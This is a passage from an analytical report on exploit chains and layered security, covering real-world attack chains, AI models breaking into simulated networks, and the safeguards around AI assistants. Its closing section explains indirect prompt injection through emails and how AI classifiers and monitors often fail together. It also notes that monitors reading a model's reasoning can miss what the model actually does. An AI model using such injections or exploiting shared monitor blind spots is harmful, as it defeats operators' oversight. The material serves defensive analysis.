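On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released fixes for two serious flaws, together called PHP2Shell. Amazon had recorded an attempt to exploit them four days earlier. On 23 and 24 October attackers used PHP2Shell against Palo Alto firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The campaign became known because the security company Dream recovered the attackers' tools and logs.

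The attackers used the PHP flaws to bypass the login check, but gained only the limited rights of the firewall's web server. According to Clubic's *PHP2Shell*, these rights would not normally be enough to change the system's most sensitive files. The attackers then used Fragnesia, a flaw in Linux, the firewall's underlying operating system, to alter protected files in the machine's memory, change the login rules and become root without a password. The whole attack took less than fifteen minutes.

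Fragnesia had been public since May. It scored 7.8, and an attacker could use it only after getting onto the machine another way. On a firewall, which has few user accounts, that would have made fixing it easy to postpone. Help Net Security's *Chinese hackers used VMware ESX zero-day* (2026) reports that CISA did not add it to its catalogue until 28 October, when it warned that attackers could combine it with the PHP flaws. An agency that waited for the listing would have acted four days too late.

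Another layer was already missing because the firewalls' owners had left the management pages open to the internet, where the attackers could reach them. In TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026), Dream says that the management page at the centre of the US breach should never have been exposed. Palo Alto's research team, Unit 42, confirmed Dream's findings on 29 October. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Actor Compromises US Government Network Via Chained PHP2Shell* reports Unit 42's estimate that the campaign affected about 0.02 per cent of Palo Alto's installed firewalls, all with management pages facing the internet.

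According to Tom's Guide's *Hackers breached 25 servers, including U.S. government-linked systems*, the attackers broke into 25 systems: 24 firewalls and one internal management server. Help Net Security's figure of 25 firewalls appears to include the server by mistake. Two of the firewalls and the management server were in the network of one organisation affiliated with the US government. On the other 22 firewalls, the attackers installed a way back in and apparently did nothing more.

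At that organisation, one firewall stopped responding soon after the break-in, and the attackers used the other to reach the internal network. There, the same PHP exploit worked on the server that managed the firewalls. A flaw in software that both the firewall and the server ran had let the attackers through what an organisation might count as two layers. They then stole login credentials and tried to create hidden accounts, though Dream could not tell whether the later steps succeeded. Dream suspects a Chinese state group, mainly because of the targets and tools, but has not identified one.

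### Five systems at Zapier

Zapier connects online services so that, for example, an incoming email can create a calendar entry. In February 2026, researchers at Token Security found a way to get from an ordinary customer's account to the software that runs in every Zapier user's browser. They reported it to Zapier and published it in May. Unlike the other chains, this one contained no zero-day and no product flaw that a scanner would recognise.

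Token Security's *Zapocalypse* (2026) describes a five-stage exploit chain. Zapier lets customers run their own small programs inside a container, a closed compartment on Amazon's cloud. The researchers found that these programs could explore their container much more freely than a sandbox should allow.

The container had started with credentials for Zapier's cloud account. Zapier removed them before running the customer's program, but copies remained in memory, and the researchers defeated the second layer by recovering them.

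The credentials belonged to a role, a kind of account for programs. The role could read 1,111 collections of Zapier's packaged software, even though it was named as if it allowed nothing. The third layer, the limit on what stolen credentials could do, was therefore largely missing.

The researchers found a token for npm, a service programmers use to publish software, in the build record of one package. Someone had supplied the token to an automatic build, and the system had kept a copy in the record. Anyone who had the token could publish new versions of many Zapier packages without a second login check, and so bypass the controls on who could release software.

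One of those packages runs in the browser of every logged-in user. If an attacker had published a malicious version and Zapier had included it in its website, the attacker could have acted as any of those users inside Zapier. Passwords and keys for the connected services would have stayed on Zapier's servers. The researchers stopped after confirming that the token allowed publishing and that the package loaded in the browser, so they demonstrated four stages and only predicted the fifth.

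A Zapier programmer left a comment beside the instructions that removed the credentials, explaining that the removal "isn't a security thing" because the role allowed nothing. The removal was meant to stop outsiders from sending annoying false reports about exposed credentials. Tarn reasoned about the sandbox in much the same way. The programmer accepted a weak layer, expecting another to protect the system, and relied on that other layer's name.

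Yair Balilti, who led the research, told Help Net Security that a different group owned each system and that each group could "reasonably conclude" that its own part was fine (*Zapier exploit chain shows how known anti-patterns compose into critical risk*, 2026). This is convincing for the people who ran the customers' containers, who could not be expected to know about a token in another team's build record. It is less convincing for the role's owner, who could have found the excess permissions without knowing anything about the other four systems, by comparing the role's permissions with its name. The token was also dangerous by itself, because anyone inside Zapier who could read that build record could have used it to publish software.

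All five weaknesses were well-known bad practices, but Zapier did not necessarily know it had them. The comment shows that at least one programmer knew the credential removal was not a proper safeguard. Zapier also had a recent warning about npm. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Zapier/Ai-Actions-React package* (2025) records that attackers took over an npm account in November 2025 and put malware into a Zapier package. The token the researchers found dated from the same month, though nothing published connects it to the attack.

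Zapier revoked the token and restricted the role within four days of the report, and says it has found no evidence that anyone else used the chain. Token Security reported seeing no alarms as it copied the packages, but without access to Zapier's logs it could not know what Zapier's monitoring had recorded. The credentials had also worked from the researchers' own computer. Token Security argues that a rule accepting them only from Zapier's network would have caught the chain at that point.

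### Where a chain can break

Each added link can also reduce the number of machines a chain works on, because every link must work on the same target. If each of three links independently works on 80 per cent of machines, the whole chain works on about half. BlueMoon's browser flaws affected the latest stable release, but its reliance on an old Windows exploit greatly reduced the number of people it could harm.

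Attackers can make up for this by choosing their targets. Dream's records show that the Palo Alto attackers narrowed about 19,000 firewalls on the internet to 240 that suited their exploit. In Cybernews' *China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network*, Dream's Kfir Fleischer says that only about 10 per cent of attempts succeeded, and that the rest failed mostly because the exploit timed out. That matches the 24 successes among the 240 targets. Any one firewall on the list would probably escape, but the attackers needed only a few successes to get into a valuable network.

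Defenders can also stop a chain after the exploits in it have worked. SC Media's *Ivanti CSA exploit chains examined in joint CISA, FBI advisory* describes attacks on another Ivanti product, the Cloud Service Appliance. The attackers used four flaws in two combinations, but three organisations stopped them. An administrator at the first noticed suspicious user accounts, security software at the second detected the intruders' scripts, and the third used clues from the other two to recognise the attack immediately.

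Chains that fail early rarely make the news, and a company that blocks the first link may never learn that there was a second. The five cases are therefore good evidence of how chains work, but they don't show how often chains succeed.

| Case | Layer | Link that defeated it | Known beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| SonicWall SMA1000 | Login check | Requests made through the appliance | Attackers had used a similar pair since June |
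| | Limits on administrators | Commands run on the operating system | As above |
| Ivanti Connect Secure | Login check | Login bypass | Ivanti had fixed part of it in one release in July |
| | Limits on users | File upload | No public warning |
| | Limited account on the appliance | Misplaced trust in settings | No public warning |
| | Integrity checker | None needed, as changes stayed in memory | The tool checked only files on disk |
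| BlueMoon | V8's checks on page code | Confusion between kinds of data | Fix public on 7 August, released on 3 September |
| | V8's memory barrier | V8 sandbox escape | Fix public but not yet released |
| | Windows' limits on the browser | Windows privilege flaw | Zero-day in older versions, with an exploit apparently from 2025 |
| Palo Alto firewalls | Login check | PHP2Shell | Attempt seen on 17 October, PHP fix on 21 October |
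| | Web server's limited rights | Fragnesia | Public since May |
| Zapier | Sandbox for customers' programs | Freedom to explore the container | Known bad practice |
| | Removal of credentials | Copies left in memory | A programmer had noted that it was not a security measure |
| | Limits on the role | Access to 1,111 software collections | The role's name implied no access |
| | Control over releases | Publishing token in a build record | Known bad practice; token dated from November 2025 |
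| | Users' browser sessions | Malicious package (not attempted) | The package loaded for every logged-in user |

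## Why do exploit chains keep appearing?

Exploit chains may keep appearing because organisations leave known weaknesses in place, because complicated systems contain combinations that nobody foresaw, because attackers can rarely beat a layered system any other way, or because attacking now takes fewer resources. More than one of these can be true, but they call for different remedies. Companies should repair more known weaknesses if the problem is neglect, but if it is complexity, a company could repair every weakness on its list and still leave a path through its systems.

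### How many links were already known?

The case for blaming tolerance is strongest when fixing one known flaw would have stopped the whole attack. In October 2026, attackers combined four flaws in Plex Media Server, which people use to stream films from a home computer, to install cryptocurrency-mining software. Hacktron reports that Plex had released a fix in early August, and that the attacks began about a day after a description of the chain appeared. Users who had installed the fix during the ten weeks before the attacks were protected from this attack chain.

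An older attack on SonicWall's remote-access appliances also relied on flaws that the company had already fixed. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the zero-days of 2025, describes a three-link exploit chain that Google obtained late that year. Only the last link, which gave root access, was a zero-day, and an outsider had to get into the appliance before using it. SonicWall had fixed the command-execution flaw in March 2024 and the login bypass in January 2025. But it released the March fix silently, without the standard identifier that a flaw needs to enter CISA's catalogue, so owners who skipped that update left the flaw open without deciding to.

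The table below sorts eleven attacks by whether anyone knew beforehand of a link in the chain. It leaves out Zapier, where researchers stopped before doing any harm. Two of the attacks have not come up earlier in this report. In July 2026 attackers combined two flaws in WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites, and in November attackers began testing servers for a chain of five flaws in GeoServer, which publishes maps and geographic data.

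| Attack | Link that someone already knew about | How long before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft email, 2023 | Signing key due for retirement | Over two years |
| Ivanti Connect Secure, 2023 | None reported | |
| SonicWall, late 2025 | Login bypass and command flaw, both fixed | Most of a year, and longer |
| SonicWall, June 2026 | None reported | |
| WordPress, July 2026 | Both flaws | A few days at most |
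| BlueMoon, August 2026 | Both browser flaws, fixed in public source code | Up to three weeks |
| SonicWall, September 2026 | None reported | |
| Ivanti Connect Secure, October 2026 | Login bypass, partly fixed in one release | Over two months |
| Plex, October 2026 | All four flaws | About ten weeks |
| Palo Alto firewalls, October 2026 | Fragnesia | Five months |
| GeoServer, November 2026 (probing) | All five flaws | Two days |

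In eight of the eleven chains, someone knew of at least one link. This only partly supports blaming tolerance, because in three of the eight the knowledge was no more than three weeks old, which is too recent to call neglect. Ivanti's customers had no reason to suspect the gap in their version, and SonicWall's had no warning about the March fix. Microsoft, Plex and the Palo Alto firewalls are the clearest cases of people living with a weakness they knew about or could easily have known about.

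Eleven attacks is also a small sample. Even if it were random, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share with a known link would run from about 39 to 94 per cent. A long chain will also often contain a known flaw by chance. If each link has a one in three chance of being known, about 70 per cent of three-link chains will contain at least one known link (1 − (2/3)³), which is close to the share in the table.

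The sample isn't random either. Investigators recognise public flaws more easily than secret ones, so the table may exaggerate the role of known links. But reporters prefer elaborate attacks to dull ones, and the dull ones often use old flaws. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit Windmill Flaw to Read Arbitrary Server Files Without Authentication* (2026) describes a typical dull attack, which used a single flaw in Windmill, a platform for software developers. Windmill fixed the flaw in January 2026, but about 170 vulnerable systems were still open to the internet in July, when attackers were using it. Tolerance clearly helps attackers in general, but we can't tell from the eleven cases whether it helps them more with chains than with single flaws.

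### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the classic account of complexity in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A pump failed, closed valves blocked the backup water supply, a relief valve stuck open, and a light on the control panel misled the operators into thinking the relief valve had shut. Part of the reactor's core melted. None of these faults was remarkable by itself, and the operators couldn't see how they fitted together.

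Perrow argued that such accidents are bound to happen in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means parts affect one another in ways the designers didn't plan and the operators can't easily see. Tight coupling means one failure leads to the next so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody has time to step in. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, though he thought they were rare. He argued that good management could not rule them out and that extra safety devices would add interactions of their own. He thought it might be better to radically redesign or give up a technology if the possible harm was catastrophic.

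Computer networks have plenty of interactive complexity. Alpine Linux, a free operating system, keeps its source code on a GitLab server that its own team runs. Hacktron reports that the team tried to fix a serious flaw in October 2026 but installed the wrong version. After attackers had targeted the server, the team installed the latest version, released only a day earlier, and was still exposed. The fix was a change to the programming language Ruby that GitLab included only in its official packages, and Alpine's server used the standard Ruby. Alpine found no sign that the attackers had succeeded but rebuilt the server anyway. The team had tried to remove the flaw rather than tolerate it, but did not know that the advertised fix depended on another component.

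A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, supports Perrow. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, a simulated company network, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a review by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Nobody deliberately included a way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models still broke into the network's research systems in every completed run. AISI had also accidentally misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the machines in front of them.

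Specialists trying to build a secure network left paths they had not foreseen, even though the network was small and had no old equipment or real users. Complexity was one reason, but AISI had also turned off one of Windows' protections because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.

### The high-reliability reply

In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, began studying organisations that ran dangerous, complicated systems with very few accidents. Their best-known example was the flight deck of an aircraft carrier, where crews launch and land jets within a few metres of fuel and weapons. They found that the crews trained constantly, checked one another's work and reported their own mistakes without fear of punishment. Even a junior sailor who saw a danger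 could stop a landing.

The disagreement was mainly about control. Perrow thought that tight coupling required strict central command, because there was no time to debate, while interactive complexity required people on the spot to use their own judgement. He doubted that one organisation could do both. The Berkeley researchers reported that aircraft carriers did both: crews followed the ordinary chain of command in quiet periods and, when the deck was busy, deferred to whoever knew most.

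In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared high-reliability theory with Perrow's normal accident theory using the history of American nuclear weapons. He expected high-reliability theory to do well because the military had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid accidents. Instead, he found a long series of near misses and sided mostly with Perrow. A defender of high-reliability theory could answer that no accident had ever caused a nuclear detonation, and the two sides have never agreed on how many near misses would count against a safe record.

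For computer security, the high-reliability researchers are most persuasive about monitoring. The State Department's analysts caught the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email because they investigated an alert that had given false alarms before, as a good carrier crew would. The researchers' argument is harder to apply to the software itself, because a carrier's crew can see the whole deck and stop work on it, but a company with an Ivanti appliance can't inspect Ivanti's code or make Ivanti fix it faster.

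Perrow's theory needs some adjustment for attacks. In the accidents he describes, tight coupling matters because nobody can intervene in time. An attacker doesn't need the failures to coincide, so slack in the system protects less against attacks than against accidents. The theory is also hard to refute. After any breach, someone can point to an interaction that nobody foresaw, and Perrow offered no precise way to measure complexity beforehand.

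### Every success has to be a chain

Suppose 1,000 attackers a year try to get through Tarn Freight's three layers, and each layer stops 90 per cent of those who reach it. One attacker gets through all three. If each layer stopped only half, 125 would. In both cases, every successful attacker has beaten three layers, so each success is a chain unless one flaw defeats several layers. A report that someone used a chain against Tarn therefore doesn't show whether its layers are good or bad. Tarn can judge that from the number of attackers who succeed, if it also knows how many tried.

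Google's evidence fits this explanation well. Charrier and colleagues found that several of the exploit chains discovered in 2025 used three or more flaws, and that phone makers' new barriers had forced some attackers to add links. Browsers accounted for less than 10 per cent of that year's zero-days, a historic low. In every newly found browser escape, the attackers had to go through a particular operating system or graphics chip rather than a general flaw in the browser's own sandbox.

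Attackers did not need a chain where a barrier was missing. On Samsung phones, one service scanned new pictures without a sandbox, so a single flaw in it let a malicious image give attackers access to all of the phone's photos and videos. A sandbox would have made the phone safer, even though an attack on it might then have made headlines as a sophisticated two-link chain.

The number of successful attacks is much harder to find than the number of flaws. Google counted 100 zero-days that attackers used in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. We can't tell from these totals whether attackers have gained or lost ground, because Google counts flaws rather than attacks or victims. If ten groups use two flaws each, and better phones then force them to use three, the count rises from 20 to 30 even though no more attacks have succeeded.

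The totals also include only the zero-days that someone has detected and disclosed, and Google revises them. Stone and Sadowski (2024), in *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023*, counted 97 for that year, and Google's first figure for 2024 was 75, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025). Stone and Sadowski also gave 106 for 2021, which is more than the 100 listed as the record in Google's latest review. A change of ten from one year to the next may therefore mean very little. Google thinks its 2025 count of 14 for firewalls and similar devices is too low, because most of them can't run the software that would detect an intruder. According to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026), Google could attribute only 42 of the 90, including 18 that it linked, definitely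 or probably, to companies that sell surveillance tools.

Prices offer another rough measure of how well layers work. Crowdfense, which buys exploits to resell to governments, publicly offered $5 million to $7 million in 2024 for ways to break into an iPhone and up to $3 million for Chrome. Its highest offer in 2019 had been $3 million. In October 2025 Apple doubled its top reward to $2 million, before bonuses, for chains comparable to those in commercial spyware. These prices suggest that full chains against modern phones are scarce and hard to build.

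But these prices are offers, and the prices paid are mostly secret. Offers also rise when more governments want to buy, even if chains have become no harder to build. And a buyer can use a chain many times, which spreads the cost of building it across many attacks. The four espionage groups that used the BlueMoon browser kit within days of one another probably did not each pay to develop it. All of these prices, like Google's counts, predate the AI models of 2026.

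### When an attacker's time is cheap

AISI's best-known test of attacking skill is a simulated network of about 20 machines called The Last Ones. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 had initially succeeded in 2 of 10.

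By summer the two best models were finishing 6 and 7 runs out of 10. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI wrote with its American counterpart, reports that Kimi K3 finished one run. This mattered because Moonshot AI, the model's Chinese developer, planned to let anyone download it. Once people can run a model on their own machines, they can remove its safeguards, and its developer can't withdraw it.

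Ten runs are too few to measure small improvements. Two equally good models that each succeed about half the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of ten-run comparisons. The trend is more convincing than any one comparison, because the newer Mythos Preview also finished a second range that no model had finished before. But The Last Ones was built with a path through it, and it had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

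Zero Energy was meant to be harder, with stronger protection and no deliberate attack path. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's older models, failed every run. Help Net Security reports that, in results published in December, GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to succeed, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, but that figure may refer to a single run.

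AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks. The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no people or AI agents responding to the intrusion. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautions that the result doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. It also found that Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws, averaging 100 per cent success to Sol's 85, but about the same at evading detection, scoring 52 per cent to Sol's 51.

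Lowering the cost of an attacker's work matters most for layers that protect by making an attack tedious. Suppose Tarn's database is worth $5,000 to a thief, and a skilled person would need 20 hours at $100 an hour to get through each of its three layers. The break-in would cost $6,000, so it isn't worth attempting. If a model can do the work for $100 a layer, the cost falls to $300. A fourth layer of the same kind would then add only $100, instead of $2,000.

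Differences between machines are one such layer. An exploit for PHP2Shell, the pair of flaws used against Palo Alto's firewalls, rarely works on a second target without careful adjustment. Hacktron found that the most advanced models could make the adjustment in hours, while the open-weight models it tried failed. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, so this protection may not last long.

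Other layers lose much less of their value. If Tarn takes the portal's management page off the internet, a thief can't reach it, however little effort each attempt takes. Monitoring also keeps its value as long as attacks remain noticeable and someone responds. A layer that slows the intruder can still help, but only if the defenders use the extra hours.

### Two days to the first probe

Attackers now react quickly to published flaws. Constantin reports in *New GeoServer RCE exploit chain seen in the wild* that they began probing for the five-flaw GeoServer chain two days after the project disclosed it. The chain let someone without an account run code on the server. In 2024, attackers used another GeoServer flaw to break into a large US federal agency less than two weeks after its disclosure, according to the security company Field Effect. CISA found that those intruders had relied on publicly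 available tools.

We can't conclude that attackers became several times faster in two years, because probing a server is much easier than breaking into an agency, and people can probe quickly without AI. In the summer of 2026, attackers exploited a single flaw in VMware's vCenter, which companies use to manage their servers, five days after it was disclosed. Infosecurity Magazine's *vCenter Flaw Exploited Just Five Days After Disclosure* reports that about 95 per cent of the 361 victim addresses appeared within the first three days of the campaign. The GeoServer chain attracted attention at least as quickly, perhaps because the project disclosed all five links together, so attackers didn't have to find the combination themselves.

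A WordPress case is better evidence that AI can do that work. *WordPress wp2shell Exploitation Grows as Public Exploit Fuels Mass Scanning* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security firm Searchlight Cyber used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a chain of two flaws in a little over ten hours. One flaw let a stranger's request skip a permission check, and the other let it alter a database query. Together they gave an attacker control of a standard WordPress site. Searchlight held back the technical details, but attackers were soon using exploits that others had published. Ryan Dewhurst of the monitoring company KEVIntel said that AI had made it trivial for his own team to reproduce the flaw.

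### The same tools in defenders' hands

Searchlight was doing defensive work, and so were the researchers who found PHP2Shell. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that two security companies discovered the flaws in August 2026 with help from OpenAI's Patch the Planet project. The flaws affected versions of PHP going back about a decade, so fixing them was a real gain. But someone leaked details the day before the fixes were due, and at least one attacker had tried to exploit the flaws even earlier. GeoServer had a similar problem in August, when a critical flaw became public before the planned release date of its fix (GeoServer, 2026).

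Finding flaws faster helps defenders only if they can also install fixes faster. According to Wiz, a security company whose figures Hacktron cites, the number of exposed machines vulnerable to PHP2Shell fell by about 67 per cent in the first week, but nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one. A week after the fix appeared, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre was tracking 757 products that might contain the flaws and was still investigating 354 of them. Even after a model finds the flaw in PHP, each of those products has to be checked separately and perhaps updated.

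Defenders can benefit more directly by using models inside their own networks. AISI staff spent two weeks using several models to search a test copy of the organisation's cloud systems, and they found and fixed several real mistakes. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI attackers on a variety of simulated networks. The attackers succeeded 41 to 100 per cent of the time against undefended networks, but 0 to 55 per cent of the time when AI defenders were present. In one military scenario, the defender kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. In a business scenario, it tripled the time the attacker needed and reduced the number of compromised machines by 45 per cent.

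Those results depended heavily on monitoring, and the AI defenders made some of the same mistakes as human teams. In a simulated network, a defending model can also act without any risk of shutting down a hospital or a payroll system. Even so, the experiment is a good reason not to treat results from AISI's undefended ranges as forecasts, because cheaper attacks should lead to more successful chains only if defence doesn't get cheaper at a similar rate.

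### What would tell the explanations apart

The attack on the Palo Alto firewalls fits all four explanations. The owners had left an old Linux flaw unfixed, few people expected to find PHP in a firewall, and the attackers needed a second flaw because the web server's limited rights restricted what they could do with the first. Help Net Security reports that Dream, which uncovered the campaign, described it as AI-assisted, though Dream had no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit. More cases like this won't settle which cause matters most, but the four explanations make different predictions.

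| Explanation | What should happen if it is the main cause | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | Victims have more overdue repairs than similar organisations that escaped, and clearing old flaws sharply reduces successful chains | Repair records from before the attacks, for both groups |
| Complexity | Well-maintained organisations still suffer chains, mostly across boundaries between teams or products | Mock attacks on organisations with equally good maintenance but different numbers of connections |
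| Selection | As layers are added, a larger share of successes are chains, but fewer attempts succeed | Counts of all attempts, including those that failed at the first layer |
| Cheaper attack | Attackers build chains sooner and use them on less valuable targets, with the biggest change where a layer only costs them time | Dated attacks by type of victim, and trials of the same attack with and without AI |

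Comparing victims with similar organisations that escaped would probably be the most useful, and insurers may already hold much of the data because they ask customers about their security before any attack and later learn which of them made a claim. An insurer could check whether overdue repairs predict a claim after allowing for company size and the number of connected systems. The case for blaming tolerance would be much weaker if they don't. If they do, the insurer could then check whether they predict chains better than break-ins through a single flaw.

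Counts of failed attempts are harder to collect, but a company can get some of the same information by hiring testers and giving them access behind its first layer to see whether the second holds. Repeating the test each year with the same budget would show whether the layers were getting cheaper to beat.

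## Do the safeguards around AI models fail independently?

Companies that run AI models add layers of safeguards to prevent harmful behaviour or misuse. Many safeguards are AI models themselves, and the few published measurements suggest that these often miss the same things. Safeguards written in ordinary code probably share fewer of those weaknesses, though they have others.

### A request to Tarn's assistant

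Suppose Tarn Freight adds an AI assistant to its portal. It answers dispatchers' questions, reads customers' emails and can change a delivery address. A dispatcher asks it to deal with a complaint.

The account check comes first. It establishes who is making the request and whether that person may use the assistant, but does not examine the request's content. It depends on Tarn's passwords and staff records.

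Next, an input classifier, usually a smaller model trained for the job, blocks the request if it looks harmful. The classifier may miss kinds of request that weren't in its training examples. It also runs before the assistant opens the customer's email, so it never checks that text.

The next safeguard is the assistant itself, which its developer has trained to refuse harmful requests. Its refusals can take account of everything it reads, including the email. But it learned to refuse from examples, and nobody can be sure that it will refuse a harmful request unlike any of them.

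If the assistant tries to change an address, a permission check in ordinary code compares the account, tool and record with a list of what Tarn allows. The check can't tell a sensible change from a fraudulent one if the list permits both. It also depends on someone keeping the list short. Darapaneni and colleagues write that excessive permissions were usually granted for convenience in the prototype and never withdrawn.

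An output classifier then checks the assistant's answer before the dispatcher sees it. It may catch a leaked phone number, but by then the address may have changed.

Monitoring compares many requests over time, so it can reveal a pattern that no single request would. It sends suspicious cases to a human reviewer. Monitoring needs complete logs, and the reviewer needs time to read them. Monitoring and review usually happen after the assistant has acted, unless Tarn makes it wait for approval.

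### Instructions hidden in an email

Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in text a model will read, so that the model follows them instead of its operator's. In direct injection the user types the instructions, while in indirect injection they arrive in something the model fetches, such as a customer's email, and the user may never see them. The attack is possible because a language model receives its instructions and its working material as one stream of text. According to Darapaneni and colleagues, training a model to give some instructions priority over others makes direct injection much harder but doesn't eliminate it.

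Prompt injection is a particular problem for layered protection because the classifiers and monitors are often language models too. Text that misleads the assistant may also mislead the model checking it, and an attacker can write instructions meant for the checker. A permission check doesn't interpret the email, so if Tarn's assistant has no access to bank details, no wording in an email will give it access. An attacker may still misuse the permissions the assistant does have.

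Code can also judge text, for instance by comparing it with a list of forbidden patterns. Persuasion has no effect on such a check, but an attacker who knows the patterns can avoid them.

One design uses permissions to contain the damage from indirect injection. The programmer Simon Willison proposed it in 2023, and Darapaneni and colleagues include it among their layers. A quarantined model reads the untrusted documents and returns only a structured summary. A second, privileged model can use tools but never reads the documents. A malicious email can then take over only a model that has no permissions. The summary is the weak point, because an attack that passes through it to the privileged model defeats the design.

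### Four layers on paper

Darapaneni and colleagues calculate how well such layers might protect an insurance company with an AI assistant. Their four layers are the model's own training, the classifiers on its input and output, access controls on documents, and the two-model design. They assume a probability that each layer will stop a given kind of attack, then multiply the probabilities that the layers will miss it. The table shows the share of attacks that would succeed as the company adds safeguards.

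| Safeguards in place | Direct injection | Indirect injection | Request for a forbidden document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's refusals | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Input classifier added | 12% | 76% | 100% |
| Output classifier added | 6% | 42% | 100% |
| Document access control added | 6% | 42% | 2% |
| Two-model design added | 6% | 4.2% | 2% |

The arithmetic is correct; for example, the product for direct injection is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06. The first three safeguards don't stop a request for a forbidden document, because the request looks innocent and only the access list shows that the employee isn't allowed to have the file.

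The book describes the rates as illustrative. A simulation of 2,000 requests of each kind came within 1.5 percentage points of the formula's results, but it used the same assumed rates, so it confirms only the arithmetic.

As with Tarn's email scanners, the result depends heavily on the safeguards failing independently. If 10 per cent of direct injections were in a language that none of the three safeguards handled, and each safeguard's overall miss rate stayed the same, about 13 per cent of the attacks would succeed instead of 6 per cent. If every attack that got past the input classifier also got past the other two, 30 per cent would succeed.

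The two classifiers also block 4.9 per cent of legitimate requests in this model. If Tarn's dispatchers made 200 legitimate requests a day, the classifiers would block about ten, and someone would probably soon ask for a looser setting.

### Where shared weaknesses come from

Safeguards can inherit weaknesses from the models they are built on. Training a good language model from scratch is expensive, so developers often adapt an existing one into a classifier or a judge. Darapaneni and colleagues warn that if the judge comes from the same model family as the assistant, an input that fools one will fool the other. Models from different companies may also make similar mistakes because they are trained on much of the same public text.

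Classifiers trained on English may also all miss harmful content in Hindi, and may do even worse on the mix of Hindi and English that people type in Latin letters.

Several layers may also rely on the same evidence. Many models write out their reasoning before they act. When two automated monitors and a human reviewer all work from that reasoning, all three may miss what the model is really doing if the reasoning leaves it out.

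A team that writes the tests for its own safeguards will tend to test for the dangers it has already thought of. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested a list of rules for blocking dangerous actions by AI agents. The list missed about 6 per cent of the dangerous actions in two collections that its developers had used to tune or correct it. It missed 53 per cent in a third collection, which covered areas the rules had not been written for, such as cloud accounts and databases.

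### Two AI judges are worth about 1.3 layers

Yang also tested whether such layers fail together, using 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of them dangerous enough to block. One layer was a rule list of 174 text patterns, written in ordinary code, and the other four were AI models acting as judges.

Two of the judges each missed 10.5 per cent of the dangerous actions. If they had failed independently, about 1.1 per cent of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2 per cent did. The rule list missed slightly more than either judge, at 13.4 per cent. But when Yang paired it with one of them, only 1.3 per cent got past both, close to the 1.4 per cent expected if they failed independently.

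Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(share that all the layers miss) ÷ ln(geometric mean of their separate miss rates)

Two independent layers score 2, and two layers that have the same miss rate and fail on exactly the same cases score 1. The two judges score about 1.3 (ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105). The rule list and one judge score about 2.1, and the small excess over 2 could easily be chance.

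Using a second judge from a different company hardly helped. A judge from the Chinese developer DeepSeek overlapped with the American models about as much as judges from a single American company did with one another.

A safeguard's score on its own was also a poor guide to how much it would add to other safeguards. When Yang included extra rules for cloud systems, the rule list's miss rate fell by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. A company that already used those judges and compared products by their separate test scores would have paid for the extra rules without catching anything more.

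These results don't prove that rules and judges fail independently. Yang could not establish independence with a formal test, partly because there were too few joint failures. In another team's collection of risky code, where every layer missed most cases, the failures of rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Some of the overlap between judges arises because certain cases are hard for any judge, and Yang's estimates of that share range from 32 to 62 per cent. Also, no attacker was adapting to the defences, and one who knew the rules' patterns could write actions that matched none of them.

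The study also shows how much can depend on human review. The judges could refer an action to a person, and one judge did so for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. That judge misses 1.4 per cent of the dangerous actions if a reviewer stops every one it refers, and 9.8 per cent if nobody reads the referrals. Switching between these two assumptions reversed five of Yang's conclusions. A company that counts every referral as a success is relying on a layer it may never have tested, as Tarn did when it wrote "sandbox" on its exception form.

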